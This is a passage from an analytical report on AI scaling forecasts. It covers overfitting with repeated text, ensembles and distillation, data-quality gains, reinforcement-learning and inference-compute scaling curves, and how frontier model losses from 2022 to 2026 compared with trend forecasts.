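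The two groups also gave opposite advice about how to use spare compute when text is short. Muennighoff and colleagues favoured smaller models trained for more epochs, while Lovelace and colleagues favoured larger models trained for fewer. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to Muennighoff and colleagues' use of basic constants from Hoffmann's runs instead of fitting their own. Both sets of runs used text from C4, a public collection of web pages, but the text was prepared differently. The borrowed constants explained only 71 per cent of the variation among Muennighoff's runs without repetition, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99 per cent. With the fitted constants, Muennighoff's formula also favours larger models.

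Lovelace and colleagues then trained the model that was optimal under each formula, using 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations for each. Hoffmann's formula, which does not account for overfitting, gave 700 million parameters and ten epochs, and the model reached a loss of 3.02. Muennighoff's original formula gave 950 million parameters and seven epochs, with a loss of 2.96. Lovelace's formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs, with a loss of 2.88. These experiments were small, but they tested predictions made in advance, which is better evidence than a close fit to old runs.

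### Unlimited compute on fixed text

Kim and colleagues studied how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They cite estimates that each year the stock of web text grows by about 3 per cent and the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens.

With the usual training method, loss fell and then rose as the researchers added epochs or parameters, and the lowest loss they reached was 3.75. They then strengthened weight decay, a standard form of regularisation that pulls the parameters towards zero and so discourages the model from memorising. For their largest models, the best setting was about 30 times stronger than usual. Once they had also retuned the learning rate and the number of epochs, loss fell steadily with model size, up to the largest model they trained, which had 1.4 billion parameters. By extending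 the curve, they estimated that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

The gap between that curve and its floor shrank roughly as 1/N, where N is model size, which is much faster than Hoffmann's exponent of 0.34 implies. Bahri and colleagues' theory predicts faster convergence when a fixed dataset is the bottleneck, though not quite this fast for an ordinary deep network. The estimate is based on four model sizes, so it is weak evidence for an exact exponent. But if it is right, Hoffmann's formula overstates how large a model must be to learn nearly everything it can from a fixed body of text.

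The next improvement was to use an ensemble, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Models that start from different random values and read the text in different orders seem to learn different patterns. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The table gives the results for 200 million tokens.

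| Method | Loss | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Usual training, best size and epochs | 3.75 | Measured |
| Strong weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 | Extrapolated twice |

The usual method would need 2.29 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.43, and 5.17 times as much to reach 3.17. Both losses are extrapolations to infinity, but the best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text.

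They repeated the experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens. The curves for all three methods fell at similar rates towards a similar floor, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. If that continued, the better methods would give the same benefit as multiplying the amount of text by a fixed factor, whatever the size of the dataset. But 15 trillion tokens is over 9,000 times their largest dataset, and each point on the curve for ensembles itself comes from two extrapolations.

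If the factor of 5.17 did carry over, it would lower the loss on 15 trillion tokens by 0.031 with Hoffmann's published constants and by 0.014 with the refit. That is far less than the reduction of 0.58 at 200 million tokens, because there is much less penalty left to remove. Still, it would remove between 37 and 45 per cent of the loss that the shortage adds. Enlarging a 4-trillion-parameter model on the same text could lower the loss by at most about 0.02 with either set of constants.

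Lovelace and colleagues independently confirmed the value of strong weight decay. Setting it ten times higher than usual cut their overfitting coefficient P by about 70 per cent. With 500 million distinct tokens and 3 × 10^19 operations, it lowered the loss by about 0.09, but it raised the loss when no tokens were repeated. Because the method helps only when data is scarce, developers with plenty of text would have had little reason to adopt it, and a trend line from their models could not reflect it.

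### Text that models write

An ensemble of eight models takes a lot of compute to run, so Kim and colleagues distilled it into a single 300-million-parameter model. They had the ensemble generate new text and trained the single model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The single model reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained without generated text.

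More surprisingly, a single 300-million-parameter model could act as the teacher for a new model of the same size. The second model reached a loss of about 3.43, which matches the estimated limit for one infinitely large model. Other researchers have found that training on generated text makes models worse, a problem known as model collapse, but mixing in the original text avoided it here. The generated text added no new information about the world, so the gain must have come from using the original text more fully.

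Developers also have models rewrite web pages into clearer or more varied prose. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* cites 6- to 9-fold efficiency gains from filtering, curation and generated text. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* includes the example of BeyondWeb, a project that reported 7.7 times faster training from rephrased web documents.

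Adding these figures to those from Kim and colleagues would be a mistake, because faster training means reaching the same performance with less compute, which doesn't necessarily mean a lower floor once compute is abundant. Some of the improvement may also come from the model doing the rewriting, if it learned from far more text than the model being trained. That helps a developer with a small dataset, but it wouldn't help a frontier developer whose best model has already used all the text there is. The self-teaching result, which Kim and colleagues obtained with 200 million tokens, is more relevant to that case.

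### Better data as an input

In Hoffmann's formula, D is the number of training tokens, regardless of how useful they are. Developers have spent years improving the text by extracting it from web pages more cleanly, removing duplicates and training classifiers to pick out the most useful documents. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability. It also warns that estimates of this progress could be off by nearly a factor of ten.

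Patel and Han (September 2026), writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast, tried to separate the two by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections ranged from OpenWebText to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They trained models using combinations of recipes and collections at five levels of compute from 10^17 to 10^19 operations, choosing the best model size for each.

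The experiments measured performance with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss depends on the text and would not have been a fair measure. Each gain is the compute the old version needed to reach a given score, divided by the compute the new version needed. At 10^19 operations, six years of data improvements gave a 12.0-fold gain, and six years of model improvements gave a 3.7-fold gain.

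Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding an effect for the model and an effect for the data explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Their compute figures are harder to reconcile with that. If the gains multiplied, the 2025 recipe on the 2025 text should have been about 44 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe on the 2019 text. But they measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The two gains therefore seem to overlap a good deal, so forecasters shouldn't multiply them.

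The experiments' small scale is a more serious limit. Chinchilla used about 60,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. They think the main contribution of model research was to make very large training runs possible, by keeping them stable and fitting them into memory, and an experiment this small can't detect that. They also expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text. Both effects would make the comparison of 12.0 with 3.7 too favourable to data at the frontier.

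The results also depend on the choice of benchmark. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because training on ordinary English web prose helps more on OLMES. The two would presumably have ranked differently on a programming test. The tuning was also limited, and Patel and Han expect the true uncertainty about the gains from models to be wider than their error bars. They kept the tokeniser and context length fixed and did not test generated text.

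The most important qualification for forecasters is that nearly all the newer collections are selected from Common Crawl, the same public archive of web pages. Filtering shrinks this fixed stock, so a developer who keeps the best tenth of the available text needs ten epochs for a training run of the original length. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their experiments on a heavily filtered collection, overfitting set in after a similar number of epochs, so filtering did not protect against the harm from repetition. Large models overfit soonest, which means the developers most likely to run short of text are also the least able to filter heavily.

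This complicates the usual practice of forecasting compute and algorithmic progress as separate trends. If much of the algorithmic progress came from choosing better text out of a finite archive, then it partly depends on the same scarce input as the scaling curve, and the two could slow down together. Patel and Han see no particular reason to expect a stall, but they think pretraining progress would lose its main driver if generated text turned out to add little. They also report a counterargument from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that much of the work on data consists of trying a filter, training a small model and checking the score, which AI systems could soon do for themselves.

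## Experiments on reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

When fresh text runs short, developers can spend more of their compute on reinforcement learning or inference instead. Both have their own scaling curves, but researchers have only recently begun to measure them and disagree about their shape. The measurements so far cover narrow ranges of compute.

### Learning from checked answers

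RL is easiest to apply to tasks whose answers a program can check, such as solving mathematics problems with numerical answers or writing code that has to pass a set of tests. In a typical training step, the model writes 16 solutions to each of several dozen problems. The program gives each solution a reward of +1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The training algorithm compares each reward with the average for that problem. If 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average is −0.5, so the right ones are 1.5 above it and the wrong ones 0.5 below. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.

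The model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 of its solutions get the same reward. A model that solves a problem one time in five has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts. That chance falls to 15 per cent if the model succeeds one time in a hundred, and to about 0.016 per cent if it succeeds one time in 100,000. This kind of RL therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds occasionally.

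Unlike pretraining, RL has no particular text for the model to predict, because many different solutions can be right. Instead of the loss, researchers plot the share of successful attempts at problems held back from training. This share cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the curve must flatten eventually, possibly well before reaching that limit. A harder set of problems would also give a different curve for the same model and training.

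### A curve with a ceiling

The first large study of these curves was by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's work by one of the processors that train AI models. They modelled the success rate R as an S-curve, or sigmoid, in the logarithm of RL compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

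R₀ is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. Going from a fifth to four-fifths of the total gain takes 16 times as much compute with B = 1 and about 5 times as much with B = 1.7.

In most of the experiments, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, holding back 1,000, chosen more or less at random, for testing. More compute meant more passes through the same problems. For the largest run, they fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the first 1,500, when results were unsettled, and then continued training to 100,000. The later results closely followed the predicted curve. The prediction also held for Llama 4 Scout, a larger model, when they fitted the curve to results up to 16,000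 GPU-hours and continued training to 45,000.

These tests were easier than they sound. For the largest run, the fitted midpoint was 10,909 GPU-hours, B was 1.70 and A was 0.645. According to those constants, the model had made 93 per cent of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 per cent by 100,000. The success rate therefore rose by at most 3 percentage points, and a forecast of no further progress would have been nearly right. For Scout, the same calculation gives a rise of at most 6 points.

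Comparing two types of curve was a better test. A power law fitted to the largest run, leaving out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, predicted a ceiling of 100 per cent. A sigmoid, or S-curve, fitted to the same data predicted 64.5 per cent, and the actual curve levelled off near 65. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 74 per cent but didn't change the sigmoid's. On this task, the sigmoid was clearly the better guide to where progress would stop.

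But the ceiling depended on the whole training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent. With the improved recipe, allowing longer solutions raised it from 61 to 64.5 per cent, and using more problems in each step separately produced the same gain. Scout had a ceiling of 71 per cent and overtook the small model with a sixth of the RL compute. Some methods that led early on finished behind others. Some became unstable, as a recipe based on DeepSeek's did after about 6,000 GPU-hours.

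Khatri and colleagues also combined their best choices and then undid them one at a time. Most reversals made training less efficient but hardly affected the ceiling. Three runs of the same recipe had ceilings within 1.5 points of the central value, so small differences between recipes mean little. A forecaster can predict the rest of a stable run from its early part, but the prediction may not apply to the next run if developers change the recipe or the base model.

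### Other curves that fit

Later researchers fitted different formulas. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), Tan, Geng and colleagues modelled the error rate, which is 1 minus the success rate, as a power law:

error rate = a × C^(−k)

They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, which ranges from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. The formula explained over 99 per cent of the variation in their results. They could closely predict how fast the largest model would learn by using results from models of up to 32 billion parameters. The exponent k rose with model size, but the gains shrank above 32 billion parameters. The formula also fitted the Llama 3 family.

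This power law has no ceiling below 100 per cent, even though the largest Qwen model solved only about 59 per cent of the held-out problems and the largest Llama model about 50. The runs were evidently too short to show where progress would stop. Training also had little effect on performance on code and science questions, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles, so an RL curve for mathematics can't be used as a curve for general capability.

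Tan and colleagues also tested what happens when suitable problems run short. They kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated smaller sets of problems more often. Up to 25 repetitions did no significant harm, but at 100 the model clearly overfitted. Repetition caused problems considerably sooner in Lovelace and colleagues' pretraining experiments, where overfitting could outweigh the benefit between eight and sixteen passes. One likely reason for the difference is that in reinforcement learning the model writes new solutions each time it returns to a problem.

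The third common formula is a straight line in the logarithm of compute, called log-linear:

R(C) = R_ref + S × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

Here R_ref is the success rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and each tenfold increase in compute adds S points. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used this line in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* because the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight and most of their runs were too short to locate a ceiling. According to Cheng and colleagues, Meta reported a log-linear rise in training scores for its model Muse Spark.

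Cheng and colleagues compared the line with the sigmoid directly. They trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both curves to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which almost doubled the compute. Over those first 200 steps, both curves explained more than 99 per cent of the variation on average (R² above 0.99).

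Beyond that range, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line. The model also trained on code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted, so the line increasingly overestimated its scores. Predictions for mathematics and for the average score were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute, but predictions for coding and planning were less reliable. The tests also covered tasks unlike the training problems, whereas Khatri's and Tan's groups checked their predictions on problems similar to their training problems.

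A close fit is weak evidence that a curve has the right form, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true curve is a sigmoid with a starting value of 20 per cent, a ceiling of 70 per cent, a midpoint of 3,162 GPU-hours and B = 1. A researcher measures it at five points spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours, then fits both a straight line and Tan's power law to the results.

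| GPU-hours | Sigmoid | Straight line | Power law in the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 32% | 31% |
| 3,162 | 45% | 45% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 63% | 66% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 68% | 85% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 111% | 84% |

Both fitted curves have an R² above 0.99. At double the compute, the predictions differ by only 3 points, which noise could easily hide. At 100 times the largest fitted compute, the sigmoid levels off at 70 per cent, the power law predicts 84 per cent, and the line predicts more than 100 per cent, which is impossible.

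The published tests extended their curves by factors of about two or three. They support forecasts over similar ranges, at least for mathematics. A forecast over a hundredfold increase depends mostly on which formula the forecaster chose, and the early data aren't enough to determine which formula is right.

### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

The widest recent comparison of scores at different levels of inference-time compute is the UK AI Security Institute's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It tested up to 12 models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on seven benchmarks, allowing between 5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt. When a model's working text grew too long, the model summarized it and continued from the summary.

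Scores on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), TerminalBench (command-line tasks) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) kept rising well beyond the token budgets that published evaluations usually allow. Published tests on Humanity's Last Exam typically stop at about 64,000 tokens, while McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million, or 78 times as many. Gains on other benchmarks were weaker. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. Testing with the same small budget every year could therefore miss a growing part of the progress.

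Some of these gains depended on feedback that a user may not have. In one version of the tests, the model was told whether each answer was right and could submit up to 999. Such feedback is realistic for code with a good set of tests, but not for a question whose answer nobody knows. It mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a software benchmark. Splitting the budget among separate attempts worked best on questions that needed no computer tools and worst on tasks where each action built on earlier ones. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so one more solution would raise a single run's score by about 8 points.

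*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared benchmark scores with the number of tokens that different models used. Scores eventually flattened for models from every release period, although newer models scored higher and could usually benefit from more tokens before their scores levelled off. The gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend over time. McFadyen and colleagues point out that time limits, caps on the number of turns and poor handling of long texts can also produce plateaus, so these plateaus are not necessarily limits of the models.

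Ruiloba Portilla also estimated how far inference can replace training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, models trained with a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with about 10^25 operations reached with 111,300. That is 14 times as many, although the article gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25. The increase in inference compute may be smaller than either figure, since a model trained with less compute is often smaller and uses less compute per token. At any given number of tokens, models trained with more compute scored higher.

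More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks designed to show this. In one, models had to say how many fruits there were, given an apple, an orange and some irrelevant mathematical statements. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85 to 90 per cent as it reasoned longer. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1 was right 70 per cent of the time in its shortest answers and 30 per cent in its longest.

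That drop for R1 came from ranking five answers to each question by length. A model may write more because it is already confused, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors. On logic puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini did better when the researchers set it to reason for longer, but at a given setting its longer answers were less accurate. The fall for Claude Opus 4 is stronger evidence, because it also appeared when the researchers varied how much reasoning they asked for. Gema and colleagues found no such harm on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

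*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked how models changed their answers as they reasoned through more ordinary problems. It found that extra reasoning began to do harm at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. Those amounts are far smaller than the millions of tokens in McFadyen's tests, where models could use tools on some tasks and replace earlier answers. The point at which more inference-time compute stops helping depends on the task, the model and whether anything can catch a mistake.

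The gains from RL and from repeated attempts also overlap. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL usually raised the chance of solving a mathematics problem in one attempt but lowered the chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. This fits their theory, in which RL can suppress strategies that occasionally work. But on the planning task BoxNet, where the Qwen model rarely succeeded before training, mathematics training raised success in one attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and success within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. Forecasters who measure the two gains separately and add them together may get the wrong total.

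### Ord's case that RL is running out

If RL and inference both improve performance, developers will choose which to expand based on their relative cost. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued that cheap gains from RL were nearly exhausted and that further gains would have to come from inference.

Ord's argument begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord estimated that each axis covered a factor of about 100. Over that range, more RL raised the score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while more inference raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. The slope for RL was therefore about half the slope for inference. Fitting S-curves to those four percentages instead of straight lines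 gives the same ratio.

Because RL's slope is half as steep, it needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain. Going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times the RL compute, compared with 100 times the inference compute. Ord checked this against a chart for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, in which scores rose from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much RL compute.

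Each new GPT generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord cites estimates that a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a 100-fold increase in training compute. RL takes twice as many tenfold increases as inference, six instead of three, so another improvement of that size would need about a million times more RL compute.

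RL was still good value at first because developers had used so little of it. If RL compute starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, the first few tenfold increases have very different effects on the total:

| RL compute, with pretraining at 1 | Total training compute | Increase from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
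| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord inferred from a chart by xAI that its model Grok 4 had reached the third row in July 2025, with RL using as much compute as pretraining. He thought the other leading developers were probably not far behind. Beyond that point, almost every tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute nearly tenfold.

In his view, that leaves inference as the main way to turn more compute into better results. RL had also taught models to make good use of reasoning that was about 30 times longer. But a developer pays for training once and for inference every time somebody uses the model, so more of the cost of progress would fall on each use.

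### Replies about slopes and costs

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agreed with much of this, including that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve and that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful. It disputed how poorly RL scales and how long the cost of inference will remain a burden.

Epoch AI considered the evidence on the first point too thin, because it came from a few points on charts with no numbers on one axis. It also expected RL to have become more efficient, because OpenAI had little reason to economise while RL was a small part of its training cost. In Khatri's experiments, which were at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of an older one.

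Such a change would greatly affect Ord's estimate. If the RL slope doubled to match the inference slope, the million-fold increase would become a thousand-fold one. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts also imply a lower figure than Ord's. If 14 times the inference replaces ten times the training, a 100-fold increase in training corresponds to about 200 times the inference. At half the slope, it corresponds to about 43,000 times the RL.

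Khatri's curves suggest an even greater difference between recipes. In the largest run, going from a fifth to four-fifths of the total gain took about 5 times the compute, while Ord's figure for going from 20 to 80 per cent is 10,000 times. The two figures are hard to compare, because Khatri's small model was approaching a ceiling of about 65 per cent on a fixed set of problems, while OpenAI's models reached much higher scores on a different test. The o3 chart also joins the training of two models, so it reflects a change of method as well as an increase in compute. We can't tell from either figure how RL will scale on a new model with new tasks.

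The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability is clearly falling fast, but the rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that it falls by roughly 5 to 10 times a year. To reach about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed around 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. Ruiloba Portilla put the median fall in the cost of running another set of benchmarks at 73 times a year, but different ways of averaging gave anything from 27 to 32,000.

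A 30-fold increase in the cost of each use would disappear in about 18 months if costs fell tenfold a year, or in about 25 months if they fell fivefold. Epoch AI warns that the fall may slow, because very small models might never have broad abilities. It also warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of cheap models trained to imitate better ones. High costs still seem more likely to delay the wide use of a new capability than to prevent it, though they could limit what the newest models do in their first year.

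Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a different objection, that the cost per task may be rising just because models are doing larger tasks. Suppose a model spends $3 on an hour-long job that a person would do for $100, and its successor spends $24 on an eight-hour job that a person would do for $800. The cost per task is eight times higher, but it is still 3 per cent of the human cost. If the successor instead spent $24 on the original job, the better performance would have raised the cost to 24 per cent of the human cost, and developers could not repeat such an increase many times before a person became cheaper.

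Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, but it illustrated the argument with invented data. As a rough check, METR's token counts can be converted to costs at estimated market prices. The median cost of successful runs near each model's time horizon stayed far below the cost of having a human do the task, and it didn't trend upward from one model to the next. That supports the objection for software tasks like METR's, but it doesn't rule out steeply rising costs in other fields.

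Ord's point about the low base still holds, because it is arithmetic that once RL takes up most of the training budget, developers can no longer increase it tenfold at little cost. His reading of the early OpenAI charts is also reasonable. But one company's curves from 2024 and 2025 cannot show that RL will always need 10,000 times the compute, and the million-fold figure comes from multiplying several rough estimates. The replies weaken the claim that progress must become unaffordable, but they don't show that RL will stay cheap.

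### Whether a pretraining exponent helps

Khatri's results are evidence against any direct link between the exponent of a pretraining curve and how much a model gains from RL. Runs that started from the same kind of 8-billion-parameter model, with the same pretraining, but used different settings and tasks had values of B from 1.09 to 2.44 and midpoints from 1,675 to 11,272 GPU-hours. The pretraining exponent could not have predicted those differences, because it was the same for every run.

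The level of pretraining loss is more informative. Shen and colleagues studied this with chess, where they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move of the solution. In 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, models with lower pretraining loss nearly always did better after the same amount of RL. The rank correlation was 0.93 at low RL compute and 0.99 at high.

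The amount of pretraining data also affected how fast RL helped. Models that had seen more games gained more points from each tenfold increase in RL, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope and the logarithm of the number of tokens. Model size had a weaker effect. Shen and colleagues combined these results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref)

L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C_RL the compute used for RL. The function f gives the success rate at the reference amount of RL, and g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in C_RL. A pretraining exponent can help predict L for a larger model or dataset, but researchers have to find f and g from RL experiments. Two model families with the same exponent could therefore gain very different amounts from RL.

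The same pattern appeared in a language model with 1 billion parameters. The researchers saved the model at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then trained each saved version further on mathematics problems. This makes the chess result more relevant to ordinary language models, but the experiment covered only one model size and one subject. The relationship also did not hold on easy chess puzzles, where the stronger models were already close to their maximum scores, so Shen and colleagues call it a local trend.

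*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) gives reasons to expect exceptions. Two models with similar scores before RL may differ in how often they produce a complete solution and in which of the necessary skills they have. In experiments with three small language models, some versions could reliably carry out each step of a task separately but learned nothing from RL, because they never combined the steps correctly and so never earned a reward. RL started working after a modest amount of training on complete solutions. Qu also cites a study by Kang and colleagues in which models with higher scores just before RL sometimes ended up worse after it. In that study, success within a large number of attempts was a better predictor of performance after RL.

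The pretraining exponent is no more useful for inference-time compute. The curves change with the task, the number of attempts and the feedback available, even when the pretrained model stays the same. In Ruiloba Portilla's comparison, models trained with more compute scored higher at every token budget, but whether they also gained more per extra token depended on the benchmark. Of two models that OpenAI released on the same day, the larger gained about five times as much per extra token as the smaller on a scientific coding test, but less on a test of customer-service tasks.

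The pretraining exponent therefore deserves almost no weight as a guide to the steepness or ceiling of these newer curves. Pretraining loss deserves some weight for comparing models of the same family trained with the same RL recipe. If Shen's formula holds for larger models, a developer who can't add pretraining data also loses part of the improvement that data would have brought to later RL. We don't know whether repeated or machine-written text would bring the same benefit, because the chess models trained on plentiful human games.

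## What loss and capability did in frontier models from 2022 to 2026

Most experiments described so far used models much smaller than the ones forecasters care about. Outsiders can rarely check a scaling curve against a frontier model, because developers keep the inputs and the loss secret. But in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released several years of loss figures. Before that, the best public evidence was a single successful forecast from 2023.

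### Forecasts of single models

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) explains how the company predicted the model's final loss on code from its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

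This is strong evidence for curves of loss against compute, since the forecast covered four orders of magnitude and was made before the result. But OpenAI held the method fixed, knew how much compute it would use and had enough text. It also chose what to publish, so we don't know whether similar forecasts failed.

Capability was harder to predict than loss. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. Most of the forecasts were good, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group of problems. On another test, models had to judge whether a bet had been wise given what the gambler knew at the time, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

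OpenAI published no such forecast for GPT-4.5, its much larger model of February 2025. In a recorded discussion that April, Alex Paino, who worked on its pretraining, said the team had aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4 and felt it had hit that mark in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better methods. By the team's account, GPT-4.5 performed roughly as expected, but outsiders can't check this without the predicted loss.

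The losses that OpenAI released later allow only a rough test. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives about 0.876 for GPT-4.5. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. If both steps multiplied effective compute by the same factor, each further step of the same size would cut the loss by 0.43 times as much as the one before, and the loss would level off at about 0.85.

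By late 2026, OpenAI had models below 0.80. The two steps may not have been equal, or later methods may have moved the curve. Either way, an outsider extrapolating from three data points in early 2025 would have predicted a ceiling on progress that did not exist.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI argued that OpenAI could get more improvement per unit of compute from RL than from another very large pretraining run, because it had so far used so little compute for RL. Applying the new RL methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would also have taken more time and money, and competitors were close behind. Prices are further evidence that GPT-5 used less compute. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $10 for GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-5 is a much smaller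 model.

The loss figures fit this account. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-4, so its base model predicted code less well than GPT-4.5's had ten months earlier. A forecaster who assumed that each new flagship would use more pretraining compute than the last would have expected a lower loss. The error would have come from that assumption about compute rather than from the scaling curve.

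### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, hoping that developers would adopt shared safety standards based on such measurements. The test text was again code from OpenAI's own codebase, the same for every model. The losses are for base models, which are models as they stand after pretraining.

Cotra and Denain made a two-segment fit for METR in which loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model. METR has since put the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

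A forecaster with these data at the end of 2025 could have extended the existing trend from a loss of 0.90, roughly that of OpenAI's recent models. The table compares that forecast with METR's fitted pace and places the break in mid-February.

| Middle of month, 2026 | Old trend continued | METR's two-segment pace | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 0.897 | 0.897 | 0 |
| May | 0.892 | 0.858 | 0.03 |
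| August | 0.886 | 0.819 | 0.07 |
| November | 0.881 | 0.780 | 0.10 |

The forecaster would have expected a fall of 0.02 by November and seen one of 0.12. The miss of 0.10 is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and a fall of that size would have taken more than four years at the old pace. The miss would be about 0.05 if the new pace was four times the old one, and about 0.15 if it was ten times.

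A forecaster using Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula would at least have allowed for a large error. With year-end losses of about 0.99, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.90 for 2022 to 2025, the three yearly changes have a standard deviation of roughly 0.04. For so short a record, the formula gives a typical error of 0.05 one year ahead. A miss twice that size is not very surprising, especially since three changes are too few to estimate volatility well.

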